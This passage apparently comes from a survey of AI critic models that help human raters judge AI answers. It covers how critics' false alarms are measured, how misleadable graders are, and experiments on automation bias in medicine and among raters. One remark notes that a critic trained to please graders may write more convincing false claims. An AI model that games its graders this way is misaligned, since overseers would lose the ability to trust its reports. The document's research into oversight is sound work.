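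Some benchmarks replace the panel with models. *MMPCBench* uses three model judges, whose agreement is 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses the verdicts of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the eight it tests, as a proxy for the correct ones. GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts. This supports the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. But an overall agreement rate combines results on flawed and sound answers, so a critic could reach 95% by rejecting every answer in a test where 95% were flawed.

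Developers can also check whether a critique leads to a better answer, without judging the critique itself. *RealCritic* (2025) does this on eight tasks with known answers, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions. Like the revision rewards described earlier, this method misses a false alarm that the revising model ignores, even if a human rater might have believed it. A capable reviser can also find the right solution despite a muddled critique. On a question with four options, a critique that says only "incorrect" improves the odds of a correct guess from one in four to one in three.

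### Graders who can be misled

To measure how often a critic makes false claims about open-ended answers, developers usually need people to grade its critiques, but the graders may believe some of the false claims. Suppose 60 of a critic's 100 claims are true, and graders accept all of these and 10% of the false ones. The critic's measured precision, the share of its claims that graders accept, is 64%. If further training makes the false claims more convincing and graders accept half of them, measured precision rises to 80%, although the critic is no more accurate.

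McAleese and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by showing graders a description of the known bug, but, as in training, this didn't help graders judge the critique's other claims. They also made sure that no contractors graded their own critiques in the evaluation. During training-data collection, contractors did grade critiques based on their own bug descriptions, and they usually gave them higher scores than independent graders did.

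A model used as the grader can also be misled by a wrong critique, as an example from Cooper and colleagues shows. A philosophical argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from two facts, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. According to a critique of the argument, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because that premise is only about what she believes. The moral assumption is in the second premise. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 repeated its reasoning approvingly and gave it 0.9.

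Developers can estimate how gullible their graders are by adding planted errors to the claims they grade. If graders accept a share *q* of the planted claims and the measured precision is *m*, then

> estimated true precision = (*m* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

With *m* at 80% and *q* at 50%, the estimate is 60%, which matches the example above. The formula assumes that graders accept every true claim and that the planted claims are as convincing as the critic's own false ones. A critic trained to please graders may well write more convincing false claims than the people who write the planted ones. Graders therefore need the same independent evidence as raters, such as the results of running the code. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts reference solutions because even mathematicians hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem.

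### Benchmark results

ProcessBench includes 1,179 sound solutions, so it can show both kinds of error. The table gives results for two OpenAI models from 2024. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus accuracy on sound solutions, so it may include replies with no usable verdict.

| Problems | GPT-4o: first error found | GPT-4o: false alarms | o1-mini: first error found | o1-mini: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
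| GSM8K | 70.0% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 2.1% |
| MATH | 54.4% | 23.4% | 83.5% | 4.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 41.6% | 80.2% | 4.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 45.2% | 34.4% | 74.8% | 8.3% |

GPT-4o's false alarms rose sharply on the harder problems. If a tenth of the solutions to OlympiadBench problems were flawed, GPT-4o would raise about eight false alarms for every error it located correctly, while o1-mini would correctly locate about two errors for every false alarm.

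Other models failed in opposite ways on OlympiadBench. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 98.5% of sound solutions, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-72B rejected 2.7% of them but found the first error in only 19.5% of flawed ones. When Zheng and colleagues took the majority of eight verdicts instead of a single one, the share of sound solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview rejected fell from 68.1% to 45.4%.

A critic that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another. On DeltaBench, where the critic has to find every flawed section of a long trace, o1-mini had an F1 of 19.9%, well below GPT-4o's 30.9%. The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, had a recall of 57.2% and a precision of 37.4%, so most of the sections it flagged were sound. Critics generally did worse on longer traces. They were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a poor choice of strategy.

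These models are now far weaker than the best available, so their scores are a poor basis for estimating how often a 2026 critic is wrong. The newer *RTLReviewBench*, described earlier, still found large differences in how often models rejected correct code. A good average across current models is therefore weak evidence that the one a developer plans to use is reliable.

### Arguments without an answer key

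Raters also judge answers about ethics, politics and philosophy, where there may be no agreed way to settle the question. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset of 951 critiques of short position texts on such topics. They assumed that people can agree more easily about the quality of an argument than about its conclusion. Experts rated how central each critique's target was to the position, how successfully the critique attacked that target, and how correct and clear it was. They also rated how much of the critique was irrelevant, whether it focused on a single issue, and its overall quality. A rating took about 5 to 15 minutes for short texts.

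The researchers compared two sets of ratings using a weighted average of their differences, where 0 means identical scores. Two of the experts differed by 0.139 on the 209 critiques they had both rated. GPT-5, the best model tested, was clearly further from the main rater, at 0.208, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

In a separate test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques (two others rated some of them) and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. Only three large disagreements remained afterwards. Most of the large initial differences came from how the experts interpreted the texts and how much detail they expected from a critique. Large differences over correctness often came from poor estimates of the share of claims that were true, and were usually easy to resolve.

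A developer could use the ratings to check whether a critic's claims about such topics are correct, or to test a model that grades those claims. But the grading model could score well by recognising who wrote each critique, because the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the researchers' long ones were almost always strong. The dataset also doesn't label the positions as sound or flawed, so a developer cannot use it to measure how often a critic raises false alarms about sound positions.

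### Calibration

If a critic shows raters a confidence level, developers need to check whether it is well calibrated. For example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Developers can group claims by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true. The average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group, is the expected calibration error.

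A critic can have a low calibration error without being useful. If a tenth of the answers are flawed, a critic that gives every answer a 10% chance of being flawed is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a rater choose which answers to check. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar problem with mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily. By that measure, only a few frontier models did better on overall ratings than a constant guess at the dataset's average, just over 0.3. The models may still have ranked critiques well, because mean squared error also penalises ratings that are too extreme or too high on average.

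Calibration also changes with the share of flawed answers. Suppose a developer tests the critic from the first table on a set that is half flawed and tells raters that its rejections are 80% reliable. If only a tenth of the policy's answers are flawed, 31% of the critic's rejections will be correct.

The source of the confidence level also matters. Agreement between repeated samples, which Jain and colleagues used, can be high even when a biased critic is wrong. A separate model's score may not reflect the critic's reliability either. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate whether code contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. A rater who relied on that classifier's score would have dismissed many correct critiques.

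### A minimum report

Before raters use a critic, its developer should report at least the following:

- The false-alarm rate on sound answers, with the number of answers tested and an account of how the developer established that they were sound. Even with no false alarms in 100 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.
- Recall and the false-alarm rate for each type of answer that raters will see, separated by subject, difficulty and length. The developer should then work out precision from the policy's error rate on each type.
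- The calibration of any confidence level that raters see, measured on a similar mix of flawed and sound answers.
- The date of the test, the version of the critic, its prompt and the number of samples per verdict, as well as the policy that wrote the answers.

A report of a critic's accuracy should name the policy, the model that wrote the answers, because accuracy depends on whose answers the critic reads. He et al. found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when critiquing its own reasoning traces than when critiquing those of other models. A developer who uses the same model as policy and critic should therefore test it on its own answers, and repeat the test on new answers whenever training changes the policy.

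## How a critic's verdict moves a rater's judgement

The harm that a wrong verdict does depends on how far the rater follows it. Suppose a rater gives an answer 6 out of 10, sees a critic's verdict of 2, and settles on 4. Researchers who study how people take advice often describe such a shift by the weight of advice:

> weight of advice = (final score − initial score) ÷ (advised score − initial score)

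Here the weight is (4 − 6) ÷ (2 − 6) = 0.5, because the rater moved from 6 to 4, halfway to the critic's score of 2. A rater who ignored the verdict would have a weight of 0, and one who adopted it would have a weight of 1. If the critic and the rater start with the same score, the weight is undefined. An average weight of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that raters compromised, because the average is also 0.5 when half of them ignore the critic and the other half copy its score.

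The weight doesn't show why the rater moved or whether they were right to. The verdict made the rating more accurate if the answer deserved a 3, but less accurate if it deserved a 7.

### Five routes to the same shift

A wrong verdict can take hold in at least five ways, and several can affect the same rater at once.

| Route | How the rater gets from 6 to 4 | Observation that would point to it |
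|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Starts from the critic's 2 and adjusts upwards too little | A number that raters know to be random also shifts their scores |
| Deference | Assumes that the critic knows better | Raters move further when experimenters describe the same critic as more accurate |
| Search for support | Looks only for evidence that the answer is bad | Raters who do their research before seeing the verdict move less |
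| Attention | Reads the passages that the critic marked and skims the rest | Marks without a verdict also shift scores, and raters overlook what lies outside them |
| Cost of checking | Finds agreeing easier than checking | Wrong verdicts lose influence when accuracy pays more or checking gets easier |

Deference is a large part of what psychologists call automation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) define this in *Confirmation bias* as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. People's reports of their own reliance match their behaviour only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

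One-sided searching is hard to observe directly. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in a language model's long answers, even wrong ones, after checking them through their own online research. They may have searched for support for the answers, but web pages that repeat the model's mistakes could also explain this. A log of their searches would help to separate these explanations.

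AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking experiment in which an AI system failed to flag some cancers. The radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A critic that doesn't mention a real flaw could similarly steer a rater away from it. But radiologists who trusted the system would also look less, so eye movements alone can't show whether the AI shifted their attention or they deferred to its judgement.

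Researchers can also ask people why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents said they changed a rating sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Such answers are useful, but people may not know what influenced them, and they may not notice anchoring in particular.

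The effort of checking is easier to manipulate. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them a larger bonus, and more when its explanation was harder to understand. The paper concluded that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice. A bonus also helps to distinguish raters who skip checking to save effort from raters who defer to the critic, because a rater who sincerely thinks the critic's judgement is better than their own has no reason to abandon it when accuracy pays more.

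Preventing one way a critic influences a rater may do nothing about another. For example, hiding the critic's score would prevent the rater from anchoring on it, but the rater might still stop reading after the passages the critic marked.

### When following the critic is reasonable

Some deference improves judgements. Suppose that the rater's and the critic's errors are unrelated and that neither scores too high or too low on average. The weight of advice that gives the smallest average squared error is then

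> best weight = *R* ÷ (*R* + *C*)

where *R* is the average squared error of the rater's own scores and *C* is that of the critic's. If the rater is typically off by 2 points and the critic by 1, the best weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. A rater who moves only halfway makes too little use of this critic.

Now suppose the critic also scores answers of this kind 2 points too low, and the rater doesn't know to correct for it. The critic's average squared error rises from 1 to 5, and the best weight to give its score drops to 4 ÷ 9, or about 0.44, so a rater who moves halfway toward that score now moves slightly too far.

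When verdicts are simply right or wrong, a rater may do best by copying the critic every time. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking model judged 87.7% of sentences correctly on its own, compared with 75.1% for their unassisted raters. A rater who always copied the model would have become more accurate, but would also have over-relied on it whenever its wrong verdict replaced the rater's own correct one.

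If a rater copies every verdict from the critic, the preference label records only the critic's opinion. Copying also produces worse labels wherever the critic is less accurate than the rater. Jain and colleagues found that on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time.

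Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain when it is worth judging advice case by case. If people can detect no pattern in an adviser's errors, they should always follow an adviser who is better than they are on average and never follow one who is worse. If some errors are systematic, people may learn to spot them and do better than either party alone. A rater makes an avoidable mistake by following a verdict despite a usable sign that it is wrong, such as a low confidence level or a claim about code that a one-minute test would refute.

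### Relying correctly on the critic and on oneself

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures that keep over-reliance and under-reliance apart. Participants make a decision, receive advice and then decide again. The researchers leave out cases where the first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from these whom the participant relied on. The remaining cases give

> relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right
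>
> relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a rater and a critic disagree about 40 answers. The critic is right about 25 of them, and the rater switches on 20 of those, so relative AI reliance is 80%. The rater is right about the other 15 but keeps their original judgement on only 6, so relative self-reliance is 40%. Overall, the rater gains 20 right judgements and loses 9, a net gain of 11. Copying the critic every time would have gained 25 and lost 15, a net gain of 10, so the rater got one more answer right by choosing when to switch.

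The sum of the two measures shows whether the rater can tell good verdicts from bad ones. Someone who switches in 70% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will score about 70% and 30%, which add up to 100%. The rater in the example reaches 120%, so they have some ability to tell the difference. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) instead divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. In the example this is 80% ÷ 60%, or about 1.3, where 1 would mean the rater has no such ability.

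These measures have spread, but when Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments for *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), they found competing definitions and metrics, which make results hard to compare. Jain and colleagues also note in their survey of earlier work that asking for an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. An experiment that does this could therefore underestimate how much raters follow a critic whose verdict they see straight away.

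### Wrong advice in medicine

Medicine offers some of the best-controlled experiments on wrong advice, because researchers can establish the right diagnosis and then plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a purported AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

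*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the equivalent of a critic's false alarm. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI assistance and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows how often readers in both experiments gave the right rating, which for these scans was "unremarkable".

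| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Scans, no AI | Same scans, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

More experienced readers were misled less often in both experiments. The most experienced were never misled by false aneurysms, but wrong mammogram categories still influenced them to some extent. Each percentage for the aneurysm scans comes from just 30 readings, so the most experienced readers' result there could be luck.

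The mammogram figures exaggerate the harm in one respect. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare their results with readings made without AI. Correct suggestions probably helped some radiologists, so the gap between the two columns combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions came from a simulated system that gave ten correct answers at the start to establish its credibility. Radiologists might follow a real product less readily if they had already seen it fail.

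The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. If these effects held elsewhere, a model that behaved like the biased one in more than about a fifth of cases would do more harm than good.

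The experiment closest to a written critique is a randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

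That average covers all six patients. If the planted errors affected only the three patients they concerned, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on those three. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But as with the mammograms, the comparison group had good advice, so part of the gap comes from that advice helping them.

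None of these experiments distinguishes anchoring from deference. Participants always believed the wrong suggestions came from an AI system, and either effect would have moved their judgements in the same direction.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

A critique gives reasons for a verdict, so experiments on AI explanations are directly relevant to critics. The hope is that raters will be able to tell from bad reasons that a verdict is wrong.

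In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 participants to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would gain little. Participants with AI help did better than people alone or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, because people accepted its recommendations more often in both cases.

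In an earlier pilot, Bansal and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting, one marking only the words that supported the AI's answer and one also marking words that supported the opposite answer. People who saw both sides highlighted were slightly less likely to follow wrong recommendations. The researchers suggest that readers who saw only the supporting words could stop at a highlighted opening sentence and miss a negative ending. A critic that marks only an answer's faults may have a similar effect on a rater.

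Later experiments had mostly similar results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) applied the paired measures and found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. We would expect this pattern if people followed advice more often without getting better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's decisions with and without explanations.

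In two medical experiments, explaining an AI's prediction did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when the system also showed which parts of the image had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw these explanations, which was not significantly different from the 11.3-point fall without them.

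Clinicians may have struggled to interpret highlighted X-rays. A written critique is easier to read, but according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research showed that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

Vasconcelos et al. found that explanations reduced over-reliance, compared with predictions alone, on harder tasks, where people would have had to work more to check the AI unaided. This suggests that an explanation has to make checking easier in order to help. A critique can do this by giving a test input and the wrong output the critic expects the code to produce. A critique that calls a function's error handling "fragile" leaves the rater to do all the checking, which makes it tempting to agree.

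### Rejecting good advice

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, radiologists' professional societies warn about both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information from an algorithm. Raees and Papangelis list several possible causes of this aversion, including people's confidence in their own ability and a belief that the system's advice is inferior.

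When the AI is good, people can lose much of its potential benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a random subset of 50 physicians access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians with access probably dismissed good suggestions, and others may have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answer. The overall scores can't show which was more common.

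Under-reliance is easy to overlook because the rater only repeats an earlier error. A general warning about AI that makes raters switch less often, whether the critic is right or wrong, raises relative self-reliance but lowers relative AI reliance. Jain and colleagues mention a similar trade-off in earlier work, where explanations that argued for more than one answer reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

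*Adjust for Trust* therefore proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, when their persuasiveness could counteract the rejection of good advice. This would require knowing when trust is too low, since a rater is right to distrust an unreliable critic.

### From medicine to rating text

The medical experiments make it likely that wrong verdicts mislead raters of AI answers too. Trained professionals followed wrong suggestions in their own field, with images, predicted diagnoses and written recommendations. Raters often know less about an answer's subject than radiologists know about mammograms, and the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled.

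The size of the effect is much less certain. The planted errors made up 30% of the main set of mammograms and half of the cases in the physicians' trial. A real critic may be wrong more or less often, and raters would adjust their trust in it based on the mistakes they could catch. A radiologist usually has no quick way to check a suggestion, whereas a rater can sometimes run the code or open the source. Such checks should make wrong critiques less harmful than wrong mammogram suggestions, if raters have the time and incentive to do them.

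*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies of AI-assisted decisions have typically used models that predict a single label. A critic's text, by contrast, can contain several claims, some true and some false, and a rater may accept one of them while rejecting the verdict. Weight of advice and the paired measures would reflect only the final judgement, so an experiment with raters also needs to record which claims they accepted.

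Experiments outside medicine do not fill the gap either. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices and 7 used simulated AI. Professional raters may judge hundreds of answers with the same critic, which gives them time to learn its tendencies or to stop checking it.

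## What raters of AI answers do when an honest critic is wrong

Several research teams have studied people who judge AI output with help from an AI system that is meant to be accurate but is sometimes wrong. Most of these experiments can't directly show how much harm a wrong critique does, because the researchers either didn't know which critiques were wrong or tested critiques only on flawed answers.

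The reaction the researchers measured also matters. A rater notices an error if they recognise that the critic's claim is false, and resists it if their final judgement doesn't move towards the critic's. The two usually go together, but a rater can resist without noticing, for example by keeping a score they have already given. A rater can also dispute a claim and still think less of the answer afterwards.

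### More criticism and lower ratings

Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage, then rate the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. Each question had three summaries. The researchers' best model wrote one, a person wrote another honestly, and the same person wrote a third with a deliberate flaw. Six raters worked on each question, two per summary, and one in each pair saw critiques of the summary. The same model wrote all the critiques.

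Unassisted raters criticised 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6, while assisted raters criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Minor criticisms and complaints about omissions increased the most, although serious criticisms also became more common. Complaints about omissions are easy to accept because almost any summary could have mentioned something else.

The lower ratings could mean that raters had accepted more bad critiques, so Saunders and colleagues turned to the deliberately misleading summaries. As the first section described, assisted raters found the intended flaw more often than unassisted raters did. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters.

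This check rules out the most pessimistic explanation, that all the additional critiques from assisted raters were invalid. Assisted raters submitted about 1.35 critiques per summary, compared with 0.85 without assistance, so the valid share would have fallen to about 46% in that case. Raters clearly used the critic to find real flaws, but most of the measurable benefit may have come from the planted flaws. Critiques that were both valid and novel rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, a difference that chance could explain.

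The check doesn't show how raters treat sound answers, because every misleading summary contained a flaw. A hypothetical rater might accept 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If the critic makes eight claims about a flawed summary and half are true, this rater accepts 3.2 true claims and 1.2 false ones on average, so 73% of the accepted claims are valid. If the critic makes eight claims about a perfect summary, the rater accepts 2.4 on average, all of them false. A rater can therefore seem discerning when judging flawed answers and still mark down most sound ones.

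Another result in the paper suggests this may have happened. Raters found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the answers from the best models. If the same share of the model's summaries in the assistance experiment was sound, assisted raters must have criticised at least eight sound summaries in every hundred. This estimate is uncertain because the assistance experiment used longer passages, which may have led to more flawed summaries, and because raters may have overlooked flaws in the answers they thought were sound.

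Lower ratings also don't necessarily change preference labels. If critiques lowered every answer's rating by 0.7, raters would still prefer the same answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried a task in which raters compared answers, but found it harder to work with, so their main results don't show whether critiques changed raters' preferences.

A later experiment has the same gap. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), raters with relevant education judged short AI answers about climate change. GPT-4 critiqued qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and quoted Wikipedia to support its factual objections. To test whether the critiques helped raters find real problems, the researchers wrote 30 examples, each with one particular issue. With critiques, a majority of three raters detected 77% of the issues, compared with 60%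 without them, a difference of about five examples. None of the examples was free of issues.

Raters who found a critique unhelpful gave the answer higher ratings, and Bulian and colleagues take this as a sign that raters thought critically instead of following the AI blindly. This is weak evidence, because a rater who already likes an answer is unlikely to find a list of its faults helpful. The researchers also warn that models may point out issues that don't exist and "wrongly" convince raters. They found that raters who had used critiques in earlier studies reported more issues than raters who had never seen them, even when no critique was available. The experienced raters may have learned what to look for, or they may have picked up a habit of objecting from the critiques.

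### Deleting the critic's comments

Raters can also show that they doubt a critique by removing parts of it, as contractors often did when CriticGPT pre-filled their reviews. McAleese and colleagues had other contractors judge the finished reviews without knowing who wrote them. Reviews that contractors wrote with CriticGPT contained invented bugs or nitpicks less often than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more often than reviews by people working alone. The contractors therefore removed some false or trivial claims but left others in.

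The assisted contractors don't seem to have deleted CriticGPT's comments at random. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of unassisted contractors. If they had deleted true and false comments equally often, their reviews should have missed more of the real problems, unless they made up for it by adding their own comments, which they did less often.

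The conditions were favourable for catching false claims. Contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and unassisted contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. A rater with five minutes and no way to run the code would probably remove fewer false claims. The code also came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem, so a contractor who believed the critic that something was wrong would have been right.

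### How much of a lower rating is persuasion

The other CriticGPT experiment with raters used answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Raters who read a critique marked down 24% of the answers the critic had flagged, while second raters who saw no critiques marked down 6% of "flawless" answers.

The 18-point gap has three possible sources:

- **Selection.** The 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general, and the flagged ones may have been worse to begin with.
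- **Discovery.** The critique may have pointed out real flaws that raters would have missed.
- **Persuasion.** The critique may have convinced raters of flaws that weren't there, or made them treat trivial ones as serious.

The possible effect of selection depends on how many answers CriticGPT flagged. At the extreme, it flagged every answer that a second rater would have marked down anyway. Unassisted raters would then have marked down 6% of all the answers, but a larger share of the flagged ones:

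| Share of "flawless" answers flagged | Flagged answers that unassisted raters would mark down, at most | Gap left for discovery and persuasion, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 0 points |
| 40% | 15% | 9 points |
| 60% | 10% | 14 points |
| 100% | 6% | 18 points |

Selection alone could explain the whole gap if CriticGPT flagged only a quarter of the answers, but almost none of it if CriticGPT flagged nearly all of them. If flagged answers were on average at least as bad as the rest, persuasion can explain at most 18 of the gap's 24 points.

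Two facts suggest that persuasion was well below this limit. Raters didn't report a serious problem in 76% of the cases, so they weren't just approving whatever the critic wrote. The experiment also used CriticGPT without the search for longer critiques, and this version made fewer but more precise claims. But CriticGPT had been trained to review code, and most of the answers contained none, so it may have been less precise on them.

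McAleese and colleagues also found that raters were more likely to find a problem when the reward model gave the critique a high score. But a high score doesn't show that a critique was accurate, because the reward model had learned to predict which critiques people rate highly. It would also give high scores to false critiques that people find convincing.

A better experiment would remove selection bias by using only flagged answers and showing the critique to a random half of the raters. Experts would then have to check the answers that only the assisted raters had marked down, to determine whether the critique had helped them find a real flaw or persuaded them of a false one.

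### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies to test whether raters catch more errors when they have time to investigate, using questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. In both, the AI argued for the answer it had chosen, a set-up known as open consultancy. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. They were judging its answer rather than its critique of another model's answer, but they too had to decide when to believe a verdict that came with reasons.

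In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered exactly three of each participant's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

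Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. If they had always copied the model's direct answers, they would have scored 75%. Participants moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but they moved further when it was right. The average shift would take someone who started undecided to 82% confidence in a right answer and 69% confidence in a wrong one.

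Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (about 38%) got that question right. The researchers read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, or about a fifth of all 192 cases, participants had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by asking about it in different ways, or both. In the other 12, participants had mostly learned nothing useful or had entered the opposite of the answer they meant. A rater with a single written critique can't question the critic, and a critic whose mistakes are consistent may never contradict itself.

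Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they started chatting. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better (73% compared with 69%). Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect either. The bonus depended on how much their way of questioning helped an AI that imitated it, not on their own right answers, so this is weak evidence about whether paying for accuracy would help.

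The second study removed several obstacles. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers and paid them at least $840 each to work through 48 questions over several weeks. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

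On average, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones. This also happened in a second wave of the study, where participants earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants may have become more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming them shows little if the mistake lies elsewhere.

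GPT-4 also gave half of the participants a list of questions to guide their research. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. In the first wave, participants with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Across both waves, they moved less than the others towards GPT-4's right answers but just as far towards its wrong ones. The list may have made them more doubtful without helping them see what to doubt. Experts judged only about 40% of its questions likely to be useful to a non-expert.

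A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more than those in the main study. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. But the group was very small, and its members were not randomly assigned.

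These results are less encouraging than those of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022). People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone, and the researchers suggested that careful questioning had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions testing factual knowledge, participants were significantly less likely to be right if their conversation went beyond one exchange. The same pattern appeared in a replication.

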